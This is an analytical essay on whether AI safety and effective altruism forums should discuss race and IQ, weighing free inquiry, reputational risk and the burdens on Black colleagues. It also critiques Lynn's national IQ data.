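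The details make the comparison more useful. Smallpox devastated the Aztecs and the Incas, but disease cannot be the whole explanation, because Albuquerque succeeded without it. Most of the soldiers who besieged the Aztec capital were Indigenous, many of them from Tlaxcala, a rival state that hoped to use the Spanish against its enemies. Pizarro arrived just after an Inca civil war. A strategist who reads this history will worry less about a machine fighting all of humanity at once, and more about governments or companies that each think they are using an AI system against their rivals.

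Ngo is right that the history is relevant, but a taboo may not have kept people from using it. Kokotajlo published his essay openly on LessWrong, and historians have written about the conquests for centuries. Jared Diamond built the opening chapters of *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) partly around Pizarro's capture of the emperor, and the book won a Pulitzer Prize. None of these accounts needs a claim about the average intelligence of Spaniards or Aztecs, since ships, steel, horses, germs, alliances and experience of earlier conquests explain a great deal.

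A related taboo is arguing that colonial rule benefited the people it governed. When the political scientist Bruce Gilley did so in *The Case for Colonialism* (2017), almost half of the journal's editorial board resigned, and the publisher withdrew the article after someone threatened the editor with violence. If humans may one day live alongside much more capable machines, it is reasonable to ask whether weaker parties ever do well under stronger ones. To find out, a researcher would have to compare colonies and regimes without deciding the result in advance, and could expect trouble if some of the findings favoured colonial rule. This example supports Ngo's case better than IQ does, although critics faulted Gilley's scholarship as well as his conclusion.

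Ngo's other example was academia's failure to deal with advanced AI, which he connected to how universities have changed over the past century. Some of those changes may be hard to discuss; a politics curriculum he drew up, for example, covers the feminisation of academia. But machine learning was overwhelmingly male in the 2010s and still neglected AI risk. Slow peer review, rewards for short-term results, and the cost of computing power are more ordinary explanations that anyone can discuss.

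Both examples rely on Ngo's belief that the principles of agency are the same at every scale, so that what we learn about firms, movements and states can help with technical alignment. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield already put that idea to use in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), which compares the difficulty of specifying an AI system's goals to that of writing a contract that covers every eventuality. They drew on economics and law, but not on anything taboo. If the scale-free theory is correct, some taboo parts of social science might also be useful, but Ngo would have to show which ones.

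A commenter on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, argued similarly that intelligence research helps charities measure the harm done by lead, parasites and iodine deficiency, and tell which educational programmes work. This is true and worth defending against squeamishness. But the argument supports studying how environments affect IQ, which people can do without addressing what causes racial gaps.

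### Does openness bring people into the field?

When LessWrong's review of *The Bell Curve* appeared in 2021, a user wanted the forum to ban posts about the book for the sake of AI safety's reputation. A moderator left the review up but kept it off the front page, explaining that limits on what people can discuss make it harder for them to work out what is true. In the argument that followed, one commenter claimed that a ban would harm AI safety by putting off future researchers. The reasoning went roughly like this:

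1. Working on AI risk takes a rare combination of traits, including careful thinking about mechanisms, a sceptical temperament, willingness to stand up to criticism, and altruism.
2. People with this combination want a kind of discussion that ordinary scientific and engineering communities do not offer, so they go looking for another community.
3. Most of them have not heard of AI safety at this point. They are looking because ordinary things frustrate them, often politics.
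4. They find a forum that discusses subjects other people avoid, and does it well, so they stay.
5. They pick up the forum's other interests, including AI safety, and some of them make a career of it.

The commenter thought that more censorship would break the fourth step. Newcomers would find the same fearful atmosphere as everywhere else, and established researchers would lose a place for intellectual play.

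There was a little evidence for this. The commenter had learned about AI safety through LessWrong and would not have stayed if it had heavily censored controversial topics. Another user had committed to the community a year earlier for the reasons described. This user felt more accepted in rationalist spaces than in trans spaces, even though rationalists fairly often argued against progressive views on such subjects. But the user who wanted the ban, who also worked on alignment, had stayed because people on the forum made sense, and thought the topics had nothing to do with it.

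The commenter called the argument "just a guess" and said its main weakness was that it counts the people the forum attracts but ignores those it repels. Some readers had clearly liked LessWrong enough to come, then left because of its political content. The commenter still expected the gains to exceed the losses, because people who want a discussion with firm limits can find one almost anywhere and LessWrong is only a pleasant extra for them, while few other forums offer polite, thoughtful discussion without those limits.

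To check this, the commenter proposed surveying people who had left LessWrong or rarely took part. The survey would ask which posts had offended them and why, what limits would make the forum comfortable or at least tolerable, and how interested they would be in returning under those limits. Organisers would also ask current members how strongly they felt about the limits and whether they would leave over them. The commenter was ready to reconsider if the limits would attract more people than they drove out, but predicted that few former members would return. In the commenter's view, most had only a marginal interest in the site and cited the offensive posts because those were what they most remembered disliking.

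This is a good proposal, though the survey would miss anyone who saw one post and never signed up. It would also count readers, while the argument is about researchers. A better version would ask people now working in AI safety what first drew them in and what nearly put them off, and ask the same of people who considered the field but chose something else.

The third step is also less convincing than it was in 2021, when it was plausible that a talented person would have to stumble on AI safety through a web forum. AI risk has since become national news, and students can apply directly to fellowships and courses. A forum that attracts people for other reasons and introduces them to the subject by accident is therefore less valuable now.

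Even in 2021, the argument supported openness in general much better than it supported posts about race. A frank discussion of wild animal suffering, cryonics or the flaws of peer review might impress a newcomer just as much. Supporters of the original argument could reply that allowing unusual but safe topics proves little, because newcomers judge a forum by how it handles the hardest ones. Some newcomers surely do, but only the survey could show how many.

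### Equality without equal traits

In 2023, when Nick Bostrom's old email about race and intelligence resurfaced, an EA Forum commenter objected that when bigots claim a group is inferior, opponents rush to show that it is just as capable. The commenter agreed that the claims of inferiority were false, but thought it was a mistake to act as though people's rights depended on the answer. The commenter argued that civilisation exists partly so that people don't have to be useful to be safe. Anyone may have a stroke or grow frail, and a decent society would still treat them as a full member.

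Peter Singer argued in *All Animals Are Equal* (1974) that equality is a moral ideal about how we should treat people, and does not depend on their having equal abilities. In *The Blank Slate* (2002), the psychologist Steven Pinker warned that if we say discrimination is wrong because all groups are biologically the same, we imply that it would be acceptable if a geneticist found a difference. It is safer to say that judging individuals by their group's average is wrong whatever the averages are. On this view, egalitarians have no need to forbid the question of whether groups differ, and forbidding it makes them look afraid that their principles depend on the answer.

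The principle that ability is no measure of rights is hard to fault as moral philosophy, and many people who reject the hereditarian hypothesis agree with it. But people can state it and still let their beliefs about ability affect whose rights they respect, as Thomas Jefferson did. He wrote in an 1809 letter that Isaac Newton's superior understanding did not make him lord of anyone else's person or property. Yet Jefferson enslaved more than 600 people during his life, and in *Notes on the State of Virginia* (1785) he had presented his suspicion that Black people were less intelligent as an obstacle to emancipating them.

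A Black researcher who is told that the discussion is harmless because nobody's rights depend on it may reasonably want more assurance. The commenter who made the egalitarian argument mentioned being more intelligent than most people, which may make it easier to be relaxed about the subject.

The argument also supports open discussion less strongly than it first seems to. It removes one reason for forbidding the question, but if nothing important depends on the answer, people have less reason to spend time on it. Several participants in the same EA Forum discussion thought the subject was permissible but did not belong on the forum. An advocate of speaking openly also has to identify something useful that discussion would achieve, and one possibility is better policy. Basic rights do not depend on average ability, but the best remedy for an unequal outcome may depend on its cause. In *Research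 on Group Differences in Intelligence* (2020), the philosopher Nathan Cofnas argued that programmes which assume a purely environmental cause may fail if the assumption is wrong. That gives governments a reason to evaluate whether their programmes work, which they can do without first agreeing on what caused the gap.

### Free inquiry as a duty

Some defenders of open discussion think that weighing its benefits is the wrong way to judge it. Ngo regards open inquiry as a serious ethical commitment, especially for anyone who runs a research organisation. He added that penalties for controversial opinions would not make him less vocal, but that they make it harder for younger or less wealthy researchers to follow the truth wherever it leads.

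In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill wrote that social pressure could control opinion as effectively as the law, except among people rich enough not to need anyone's goodwill. He compared depriving people of their livelihood to putting them in prison. His reasons for protecting unpopular opinions do not assume that the opinions are true. A silenced opinion may be true, or it may be mostly false but contain something that the accepted view leaves out. Even if it is completely false, people who never have to answer it will hold the correct view as a prejudice, without understanding the grounds for it.

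The history of IQ research illustrates Mill's last point. James Flynn, a political philosopher and committed egalitarian, took up the subject to answer Arthur Jensen. He published a book-length reply in 1980 and went on to document large rises in IQ scores around the world. The Dutch figures that Ned Block used against *The Bell Curve* come from Flynn's work. Egalitarians gained one of their best arguments because Flynn took Jensen's case seriously enough to examine the data. Flynn later wrote a book defending free speech at universities, and in 2019 its publisher dropped it over concerns about its contents.

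In *Should Scientists Study Race and IQ? Yes* (2009), the psychologists Stephen Ceci and Wendy Williams defended research on racial and sex differences, though they did not think genes explained the gaps between groups. They feared that if scientists could not ask certain questions, the accepted answers would come to resemble religious doctrine. One EA Forum commenter, who also thought the evidence was against a genetic explanation, pointed out that people who hear only that a subject is forbidden may never learn how weak the case for the forbidden claim is. Singer, Jeff McMahan and Francesca Minerva have since founded the *Journal of Controversial Ideas*, which reviews papers in the usual way but lets authors publish under pseudonyms.

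Philip Kitcher gave one of the most careful replies to Mill in *An Argument about Free Inquiry* (1997). Mill's defence works only if open debate tends to correct errors, and Kitcher described conditions in which it doesn't. Suppose a society already looks down on a group and is eager to believe that its members are less able. When researchers investigate, the public will tend to exaggerate evidence for the claim and overlook evidence against it, and belief in the claim will make the members' lives worse. The research is then likely to do harm even if it is honest and its results are weak or negative, so Kitcher concluded that scientists in such a society have a moral reason not to do it. He still opposed an official ban, partly because people would take it as proof that the authorities were hiding something.

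A defender of free inquiry can question whether public bias still favors the hereditarian hypothesis, at least among academics and AI researchers, who face much heavier penalties for accepting it than for rejecting it. But members of communities that are proud of having believed unpopular truths may be biased too, giving a claim extra credit because respectable people dislike it. To guard against both biases, a forum that allowed the subject would need people who know the genetics well and are willing to spend their free time correcting mistakes, and AI safety has few such people.

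Mill himself put limits on free expression. He thought a newspaper should be free to print that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the state could punish someone for shouting it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. Many AI safety researchers also accept limits and would not publish instructions for making a pathogen. A duty of free inquiry therefore has to allow some exceptions. Its defenders can still insist that anyone who wants an exception explain how the harm would occur, as biologists can with the pathogen, and not just object that a claim is offensive.

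The duty also differs between institutions. A university exists to support inquiry on every subject, and the University of Chicago's *Kalven Report* (1967) proposed that it do so by staying neutral as an institution and leaving individual scholars free to criticise and dissent. An alignment organisation with 30 employees has a much narrower purpose and, like a cancer laboratory, has no obligation to host research on race. It could still follow Chicago's approach by taking no position on subjects outside its work and making clear that employees who discuss them elsewhere speak for themselves. That protects inquiry with fairly few drawbacks when outsiders separate employees' views from the organisation's, but a small organisation cannot count on them to do so.

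## The case for leaving the subject alone

Many people in AI safety want to avoid the subject of race and intelligence whatever the truth about it. They include people who reject the hereditarian hypothesis, people who privately find it plausible, and people who have never looked at the evidence. They agree that the field has little to gain from discussing it and a lot to lose.

Declining to take a stand can be honest as well as prudent. In *do better please*, an EA Forum discussion, one participant drafted a reply for anyone pressed for an opinion. The person replying lists the fields an informed person would need to know, including molecular behaviour genetics and transracial adoption studies, admits to not having put in the time, and asks whether the questioner has. Nearly everyone in AI safety could truthfully give this answer. But someone who gives it can't also confidently accept or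 reject the hypothesis, so a colleague who wants to hear it rejected may find the answer evasive.

### The dispute over a book review

The fullest argument about keeping the subject away from AI safety took place on LessWrong in 2021, in the comments on *[Book Review] "The Bell Curve" by Charles Murray*. The user lsusr had summarised the book, including its long chapters on class among White Americans, and agreed with much of it. But lsusr rejected some of its reasoning about race, such as its use of low African test scores as evidence that conditions in America had not depressed the scores of Black Americans.

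Ruby, a LessWrong moderator, left the review up as a "personal blog" post, which anyone could read and readers could downvote, but which the front page did not promote. The moderators could instead have blocked it or privately suggested that the author publish it elsewhere. Ruby was willing to block topics that would attract more attention than they were worth, but thought that blocking this review would give "the fear of adversaries too much control". Ruby had also found it useful to learn what the old controversy was about, and expected to reconsider if posts like this became a trend.

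Rafael Harth wanted a ban on posts about the book. Harth agreed that the review was valuable, but thought it had more potential for backlash than anything else Harth remembered seeing on LessWrong. A potential contributor might hear that the site was a home for racism and never visit. A left-wing effective altruist might decide that every cause connected with existential risk was tainted. Far-right readers might also arrive and leave stupid comments, which a journalist might then write about.

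Another user, anon03, made a milder request, suggesting that lsusr could have published the review on another site and linked to it from LessWrong, chosen a less provocative title, and explained sympathetically why the book had hurt people. anon03 thought most people see hosting racist material as much worse than linking to it. At the time, saying publicly that one used LessWrong carried little reputational risk, and anon03 regarded this as a public good that posts like the review endangered.

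Defenders of the review wanted no new restrictions. One said its title was about as neutral as possible and anyone offended by it was being unreasonable. anon03's side replied that reasonable people often trust bad sources. Someone who had always heard that Murray was a notorious racist would see the book treated as an ordinary work of social science and might leave before reaching any criticism of it. A few introductory sentences might keep that reader. But another user pointed out that Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, had used plenty of disclaimers when discussing Murray and was still the subject of a hostile article in the *New York Times*.

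### From a few posts to a catastrophe

Harth was less worried about the next week than about the next few decades. The argument went roughly like this:

1. AI risk will become a major political issue, perhaps in ten, twenty or forty years.
2. People who dislike the field's conclusions will then look for damaging associations, and will find old posts in web archives.
3. A few posts a year on subjects like race and IQ will give them plenty to find, especially if the community never develops a norm against such posts.
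4. The public will come to associate worrying about AI with opposing social justice. The worry will lose status, AI companies will take safety less seriously, and fewer people will do alignment research.
5. Because the result could be a catastrophe, preventing even a small increase in its probability is worth the loss of a few posts.

Another commenter imagined how the fourth step might happen inside a company. A team is building a very powerful AI system, and someone mentions that it needs a certain component to be safe. The project leader vaguely remembers the idea as a pet issue of "those Bell Curve bros" and goes ahead without the component. The leader is wrong to judge a technical claim by the people associated with it, but this mistake is very common.

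The first step happened much sooner than Harth expected. One scenario had Elon Musk making AI risk mainstream in about fifteen years. In March 2023, less than two years after the review, Musk and thousands of others signed an open letter calling for a pause in developing the most powerful AI systems. The other steps are less certain. Companies also have commercial and legal reasons to care about safety, and a government frightened by a cyberattack may not care what a forum once published about IQ.

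Harth thought the restriction would affect fewer than five posts a year. LessWrong already discouraged political posts, and Harth believed that this had done no noticeable harm to discussion of other topics and that the new rule would add perhaps 10% to the interesting topics already off-limits. Ruby and others replied that the politics norm had made the forum worse at discussing politics, which was a real sacrifice even if it was worth making.

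One defender of the review compared Harth's reasoning to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomically large reward tomorrow. You think the stranger is almost certainly lying, but if you multiply the reward by its tiny probability, you may conclude that you should hand over the wallet. Anyone who reasons this way can be talked into almost anything. The defender thought Harth was accepting a sure loss now to avoid a disaster that would probably never happen.

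Harth's rough estimate, given earlier in the exchange, was that the full sequence of events was significantly less than 50% likely, but nowhere near unlikely enough to ignore. People insure their houses against fires that are much less likely than that. This answers the charge of mugging if the estimate is even roughly right, but the estimate covers the whole scenario, and the forum had to decide how much its own posts contributed. A single review probably contributes almost nothing. Allowing five such posts a year for twenty years would produce a hundred of them, so it makes more sense to assess the policy than the review.

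Some defenders also thought the forum was too small to attract a scandal. One guessed that it had about a hundredth of the readership of Scott Alexander's blog, though traffic estimates posted in the thread put the blog at only about 1.7 times LessWrong's size. The same defender pointed out that the *Washington Post* had reviewed Murray's latest book critically that year without calling him a racist, which suggested that a review on a forum would not cause much controversy. Harth accepted that the immediate risk was low, but did not want to rely on staying unnoticed.

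### What the decision depends on

Harth asked for a cost-benefit calculation, even one with invented numbers, and gave a rough one. The three dangers scored −5, −20 and −20. Being able to discuss the book scored +1, and attracting people who like a forum where people aren't afraid of hard subjects scored +2. The total is −42, but each score combines how likely something is with how bad it would be, so critics can't easily say which part they dispute. Harth also came to accept that the review was about as likely to attract people in the short run as to put them off, which undermines some of the negative scores.

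It is clearer to separate the quantities. A restriction is worth having if:

(p − q) × L > c

Here p is how much the restriction reduces the probability of an AI catastrophe by protecting the field's reputation, and q is how much it increases that probability by driving away researchers or making their thinking worse. L is how bad the catastrophe would be, and c is the ordinary value of the lost posts to the people who would have read them. With L set at 100,000 and c at 10, some invented numbers give:

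| Assumption | p | q | (p − q) × L | Restrict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly protects the field's reputation | 0.10% | 0.02% | 80 | Yes |
| Critics soon find something else to attack | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0 | No |
| Drives away useful researchers | 0.10% | 0.15% | −50 | No |

A large L does not favour either side, though Harth's argument gets much of its force from it. Making the catastrophe ten times worse would change the first result to 800 and the last to −500. When L is large, c is unimportant and the decision depends on whether p is larger than q. Harth's main opponent held that small increases in censorship themselves raise existential risk, mostly through their effect on recruitment, so the two disagreed about which is larger.

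Nobody in the thread had measured p or q. For a rule that affects five posts a year, q is probably very small, since few researchers would leave over posts they could read elsewhere. It has probably also fallen since 2021, because people no longer need a forum to discover AI safety. p has probably risen, because journalists and politicians now have more reason to investigate the field. These changes strengthen the case for a narrow restriction but do little for a broad one, which would drive away more researchers and prevent more useful discussion.

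Another participant gave three considerations that help explain why LessWrong tried to limit this kind of risk without eliminating it. First, people have reputations to protect and care about what they are associated with, which was one reason the Alignment Forum, a sister site for technical research, had a separate web address. Second, some valuable people won't put up with taboos. Robin Hanson, for example, might find it harder to come up with many of his ideas if he had to keep thinking about political safety. Third, AI alignment, LessWrong's core subject, might itself become political, as it had been within computer science departments for years. A community used to avoiding political risk might then avoid the subject it was created to discuss.

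The user steven0461 found the last two considerations unconvincing in the case of Murray. Hanson could still write about aliens or the economics of simulated minds, and he had his own blog for everything else. The rule steven0461 proposed would keep out highly inflammatory topics unless they were crucial to the site's core interests, so it could not have stopped anyone from discussing alignment. This exception is a good safeguard, but somebody has to decide which topics are crucial. Richard Ngo thinks much of the taboo social science he reads is relevant to AI strategy, and moderators who had never read it might find it hard to judge whether he is right.

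### The calculator that won't display 13

In an earlier LessWrong debate about politics, one user compared a community with taboos to a calculator for people who are terrified of the number 13. Suppose mobs burn down any factory whose calculators display it. A manufacturer could build a normal calculator and add a final step that shows an error message whenever the answer is 13. Or it could try to invent a new mathematics in which 13 never comes up, which would probably give wrong answers to many other sums too. The error message would hardly bother anyone, and someone calculating cosines would never see it, because a cosine is never greater than 1.

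The user thought AI safety should copy the calculator with the error message. People would follow the evidence as usual, but decline to discuss a few questions that rarely come up in their work. If one of these questions proved essential, the community would consult widely, then discuss it and accept the damage. The user also wanted people to work to make society less afraid of 13, but did not think a calculator company should do this by letting its factory burn down.

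The opposing side pointed out that 13 is also a step in other sums, such as (6 + 7) + 1. A machine that blocks 13 only from its final display can still do this sum by itself. But researchers often divide the steps among themselves, and if the first person isn't allowed to say "13", the second can't add 1. Someone else objected that a manufacturer can add the error message safely only because it already understands addition. People who are still working out the rules from examples could go badly wrong if one is hidden, and nobody understands politics or human preferences as well as a manufacturer understands addition.

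Both objections are sound, but their importance depends on how often the taboo subject comes up. It would come up constantly if the taboo covered all of politics, since AI strategy involves governments, companies and wars. The cause of racial IQ gaps almost never comes up in the field's technical work, so avoiding it would hinder that work very little.

### Would critics simply find another offence?

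Several people in the 2021 thread thought that removing the review would achieve nothing, because people who want to condemn LessWrong will always find a reason. If they can't use *The Bell Curve*, they might decide that technological forecasting is offensive. A commenter who favored caution replied that critics need an audience. Much of society already considered *The Bell Curve* offensive but not forecasting, so anyone who called forecasting offensive would look silly. Someone replied that this was a fantasy, because society takes offense at whatever it is told to, and that can change overnight.

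One user had seen this happen during Amy Coney Barrett's Supreme Court confirmation hearings in 2020, when "sexual preference", a phrase the user had used without malice, suddenly became a sign of bigotry. The user argued that a restriction that seemed easy to accept in 2020 might not stay that way in 2025 or 2030. Harth was not persuaded. No book as inflammatory as *The Bell Curve* had appeared in the previous ten years, and Harth was willing to bet that none would appear in the next ten.

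History supports Harth on this taboo. Race and IQ has been an explosive subject since at least Arthur Jensen's work in 1969, while arguments over individual words fade. One of steven0461's opponents acknowledged a lasting reason for the difference. Members of a group have an incentive to discredit research that makes them look bad, whether or not it is true, and people who see themselves as the group's rivals have an incentive to promote it. Technological forecasting creates no such conflict between ethnic groups.

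Still, avoiding one subject protects the field only from critics who care about that subject. Another participant noted that Émile Torres was already linking longtermism, the view that shaping the far future is a key moral priority, to white supremacy because of its central ideas. A ban on posts about IQ would not have addressed that criticism. The kinds of association that do damage also change when political power changes hands. In July 2025 the American president issued an executive order against "woke AI". A rule designed only to avoid offending the left would have given the field little protection then, but a rule that kept out inflammatory material from both sides might still have helped.

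The two sides also disagreed about what giving way would teach people. One user argued that avoiding whatever offends your opponents is a terrible way to bargain, because it lets them control what you can say. Another compared giving way to paying ransomware criminals, who lock a company's files and demand money for the key. Each company may be better off paying, but society would be better off if nobody did. Someone on the cautious side thought people who take offence are more like Godzilla, who flattens buildings when something hurts him and isn't trying to negotiate. If he can't be stopped, it makes sense to keep him away from the most important buildings.

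As his opponents pointed out, people respond to incentives more than Godzilla does. But LessWrong has very little influence over those incentives. People learn whether taking offence works from universities, employers and newspapers, and hardly anyone would notice what a forum did about one book review. Whether the forum gives way or resists would therefore have little effect on future demands. This is a good reason for a small organisation to avoid a fight over something it doesn't need.

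Fighting also affects how outsiders see the field, because people judge what a group cares about by what it is willing to suffer for. If an alignment organisation loses funders or allies defending a discussion of race and IQ, observers may reasonably conclude that the subject matters to its work, even if its staff say they were defending open discussion in general. But attempts to suppress a post can also make its subject seem important. The review attracted 135 comments, many of them about whether it should be on the site, and Harth's call for a ban started one of the longest arguments.

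### Compromises

People on both sides suggested ways to reduce the risk without forbidding anyone to discuss the subject. One is to move the discussion to a separate venue. Alexander's readers had done this with their arguments about politics and culture, which they first confined to a single thread on the blog's Reddit forum and later moved to a separate forum called The Motte. In the debate about calculators, one of LessWrong's fiercest critics of self-censorship said that "take it to The Motte" was a reasonable demand. Another user looked through the posts there and thought the rationalist community would have been no more wrong on any major issue without them. This supports keeping such discussions separate from the rest of the community, though it also suggests that they had done little good.

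Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, preferred to move such conversations offline, where he thought they would be better and nobody would be tainted by other people's views. Critics found this much more burdensome than moving to another website. A private conversation helps only the people in the room, who can't link to it later, and it excludes anyone who lives far from the field's main cities or doesn't know the right people.

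LessWrong's compromise was to keep the post but not promote it. This avoids punishing the author and leaves the text available to anyone who wants it, while keeping most casual visitors from coming across the subject. But it does little about the danger that worried Harth most. A hostile journalist can link to an unpromoted post just as easily, and few readers will know or care that it never reached the front page.

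A published list of banned topics would be clearer. Authors would know the rules before spending a week on a review, and moderators would not have to make a new decision under pressure each time. Supporters add that a gap misleads nobody if the forum declares it openly. A fair ban would also have to cover rebuttals. One participant in the earlier debate had learned from another member, Jim Babcock, that it is generally unethical to argue against a claim people get punished for making, because the other side can't reply. The forum would therefore lose explanations like Lewontin's seeds along with arguments for the hereditarian hypothesis. The list could also attract press coverage, since a journalist might ask why an AI forum needed a rule about race and IQ.

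Pseudonyms protect the author but not the forum. A researcher can use one to discuss a taboo subject without attaching an employer's name to it, at least until someone identifies them. But lsusr wrote under a username, and this did not reassure Harth, who was worried about what people would think of LessWrong. Using a pseudonym at a separate venue would protect both. It would not help someone like Ngo, who wants to argue for his political views under his own name, and whose prospective employer would be associated with them wherever he published.

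## The case for rejecting the claims outright

Some people in AI safety and effective altruism object to the hereditarian hypothesis itself. They think the evidence for it is poor, that governments have used ideas like it to justify coercion, and that treating it as an open question harms their colleagues. They also think the cautious camp has misdescribed the problem, because a colleague who avoids the hypothesis only because journalists might notice still treats it as possibly true, and perhaps as an awkward truth.

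### Who bears the burden of the discussion

In January 2023 Nick Bostrom apologised for an old email he had sent to the Extropians' list. He had written that Black people were more stupid than White people, added that he liked the sentence and thought it true, and used a racial slur. Habiba Banu replied on the EA Forum that the view was wrong, harmful and reckless, and that Bostrom's apology dwelt on the email's age and the risk of smears but left out the history of such ideas. Banu did not want to forbid the subject, but she found it so stressful that she said in advance she would not debate it at length in the comments on her post.

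A Black researcher in a discussion like this has work to do that White colleagues can skip. The discussion is partly about how able Black people tend to be, in a field that admires intelligence more than almost anything else. Others may discount the researcher's arguments as self-interested, or take their silence for agreement. Arguing well also takes weeks of reading about genetics that has nothing to do with their job. Peter Singer's point that rights don't depend on ability doesn't help much, because colleagues can fully respect someone's rights and still expect less of their work.

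Not everyone who might bear this burden objects to the discussion. A Black Nigerian commenter living in Britain thought slightly better of Bostrom for refusing to profess views he didn't hold, but had no wish to discuss race and IQ. A psychologist with Asperger's syndrome feared that harsh norms would drive out autistic people, who may find it hard to predict what will offend. Another autistic commenter answered that free discussion of race and IQ made him feel sick and anxious rather than welcome. The psychologist's defence also doesn't fit Bostrom's email very well, since he chose the sentence because it was offensive.

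The burden can also change who stays in the community. In the comments on *An instance of white supremacist and Nazi ideology*, an EA Forum post from 2024, the user titotal described a possible spiral in which some people who dislike racism leave, the remaining group becomes more tolerant of it, and more people leave as a result. Nobody has shown that this happened on the forum, and it would be hard to show because people who drift away seldom explain why. But allowing the subject favors some members over others just as much as excluding it does.

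A discussion can be worth having even if it burdens the people it concerns. In 2002 Harriet McBryde Johnson, a disabled lawyer, went to Princeton to debate Peter Singer, who thought the law should let parents end the lives of some severely disabled newborns. She had to argue politely with someone who believed her parents should have had the option of killing her. Effective altruists still need to compare treatments that extend life with treatments that prevent disability. Some of those comparisons will upset disabled people, but they help charities decide where to send money. AI researchers have not named a decision in their work that depends on the cause of racial IQ gaps, so even a modest burden from discussing it is hard to justify.

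### *Mankind Quarterly* and the national IQ data

In October 2023 an EA Forum user writing as Ives Parr proposed using genetic enhancement to end global poverty. Parr argued that genes largely determine IQ, that nations differ in IQ for genetic reasons, and that education does little to raise true intelligence. Parr repeatedly cited the psychologist Richard Lynn, and a commenter objected that the post also relied on *Mankind Quarterly*, a journal with "nasty associations".

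*An instance of white supremacist and Nazi ideology* cites the historian Francesco Cassata's finding that the men who founded the journal in 1960 all had ties to the neo-Nazi or neo-fascist far right. One of the journal's first advisers was Otmar von Verschuer, a geneticist who had belonged to the Nazi Party. Lynn, who called himself a scientific racist, said in 1994 that people should think realistically about "phasing out" the populations of incompetent cultures.

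Parr replied that the founders' beliefs were a very weak reason to dismiss an article from 2022, that prestigious journals avoid the subject, and that readers should judge the argument. Parr also complained that the critic had quoted a passage about birth restrictions without mentioning that it went on to oppose them. The complaint was reasonable, but the data were a bigger problem for Parr than the quotation.

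Lynn and the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen published their national IQ figures in 2002. The population researcher Rebecca Sear (2023), in *The persistence of eugenics in mainstream journals highlights major gaps*, reports that the figure for Angola comes from 19 people and the figure for Eritrea from children in orphanages. The dataset's average for sub-Saharan Africa is 70. If scores there follow a bell curve, half the population would score below 70, the usual threshold for intellectual disability. People with that disability often need help with everyday tasks, so the average is very hard to believe as a measure of ability.

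Small samples add noise, which could push the figures up or down, but selection is worse because it can push them all in one direction. Suppose six studies of a country report average IQs of 66, 70, 74, 82, 86 and 90. Together they average 78, but discarding the last three as unrepresentative lowers the average to 70 without changing any scores. Lynn never published a rule for choosing samples, and a review of the African studies found that the ones he left out tended to show higher scores. Jelte Wicherts and colleagues estimated in 2010 that the African average was about 82 by British norms, which would put about a fifth of people below 70, rather than the half implied by an average of 70. Even the higher estimate reflects schooling and familiarity with tests.

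Some criticisms of the data are weaker. For example, testing children is not a flaw in itself, because IQ tests compare children with others of the same age. But Parr could not have inferred a genetic cause even from perfect national averages. Warne (2022), who is more sympathetic to this research, writes that the dataset cannot by itself explain why countries differ.

Lynn's data have also misled people who favour environmental explanations. A 2010 paper in *Proceedings of the Royal Society B* found that infectious disease was the best predictor of a country's average IQ, which would suggest that better health care could raise scores. Retraction Watch's *Do some IQ data need a 'public health warning?'* (2024) reports that the journal retracted the paper because it relied on Lynn and Vanhanen's figures. Sear has identified 174 studies that use the data and has written to 18 journals, but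 Retraction Watch's *Meet the researcher aiming to halt use of 'fundamentally flawed' database* counts only two retractions as a result. One researcher who used the data said they had been studying economic growth and had not understood the controversy. Citing Lynn is therefore weak evidence of a person's politics, although the man who murdered ten people in a racist attack in Buffalo in 2022 did cite work based on Lynn's data in his manifesto.

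Parr was right that a source's history can't refute an argument, but that history should affect how much readers take on trust. Suppose you think it 50% likely that a country's average score is very low, and a compiler then reports that it is. If the compiler would report this 95% of the time when it is true and 10% of the time when it is false, your confidence should rise to about 90%. A compiler who wants low scores might report this 95% of the time when it is true and 90% of the time when it is false, in which case your confidence should rise only to about 51%. The compiler's prejudice makes the report nearly worthless as evidence, but it doesn't show that the average is high.

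A researcher's history matters less once other people have checked the work. Lynn's politics gave readers a good reason to look closely at his samples. The samples turned out to be bad, so even a reader who knew nothing about his politics should now reject the figures.

### Choosing which experts to trust

After Bostrom's apology, one EA Forum commenter asked why rationalists appealed to a scientific consensus on race and IQ when they were so quick to question experts on Covid and AI. Others replied that rationalists accept the consensus on most subjects, including vaccines, evolution and climate change. They also pointed out that when some published reviews favoured ivermectin as a Covid treatment, Scott Alexander examined the studies in detail. One person guessed that nobody had done the same for race and IQ because it would cause too much offence. If nobody has, most rationalists with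 a firm opinion on the subject are relying on other people's judgement.

Alexander has described how this can happen. In a passage that a participant in the Parr dispute quoted, he said he was alarmed to find two surveys in which more experts attributed the gap to both genes and environment than to environment alone, by about three to one in one survey and four to one in the other. He couldn't find a survey that showed the opposite, and asked readers to tell him if the two he had found were flawed. He said he had gone back and forth on the question many times and was far more certain that all people are morally equal.

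Both surveys reached few geneticists, and the later one had a very low response rate. A rationalist would put very little trust in a drug trial that lost four-fifths of its patients. But the same scrutiny applies to people who reject the hypothesis because "the science is settled". Another participant in the Parr dispute, who was appalled by the hereditarians, thought many liberals were too frightened of the subject to learn about it, so they called it debunked and said no more. Curious people then concluded that someone was hiding the truth.

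The behaviour geneticist Eric Turkheimer compares a claim about Black people's intelligence with the claim that Jews are genetically more materialistic than other people. Materialism is measurable and probably heritable to some degree, and no study has ruled out a genetic difference. Hardly anyone in AI safety would call the claim about Jews a live hypothesis, so Turkheimer asks why they would treat the claim about intelligence differently. One forum user replied that a theory shouldn't lose credibility because it resembles something antisemites believe. That is true, but Turkheimer objected to both claims because they lack evidence.

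Turkheimer holds that scientists have not shown any group difference in complex behaviour to be genetic or environmental, in any proportion. That is a good reason to stop speculating about genes, but critics can't use it to prove that the genetic contribution is exactly zero.

### Research that does harm whatever it finds

*Two Millian Arguments* explains that Philip Kitcher's case against research on group differences relies on two asymmetries. The epistemic asymmetry is that the public is biased in weighing the evidence. The political asymmetry is that wider belief in a group's inferiority would hurt its members much more than wider disbelief would help them.

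Invented numbers show how the epistemic asymmetry works. The last two columns give the change in the share of the public that believes the claim:

| Result of the research | Chance | Fair-minded public | Prejudiced public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence against the claim | 20% | −12 points | −2 points |
| Unclear | 60% | 0 | +3 points |
| Evidence for the claim | 20% | +12 points | +15 points |
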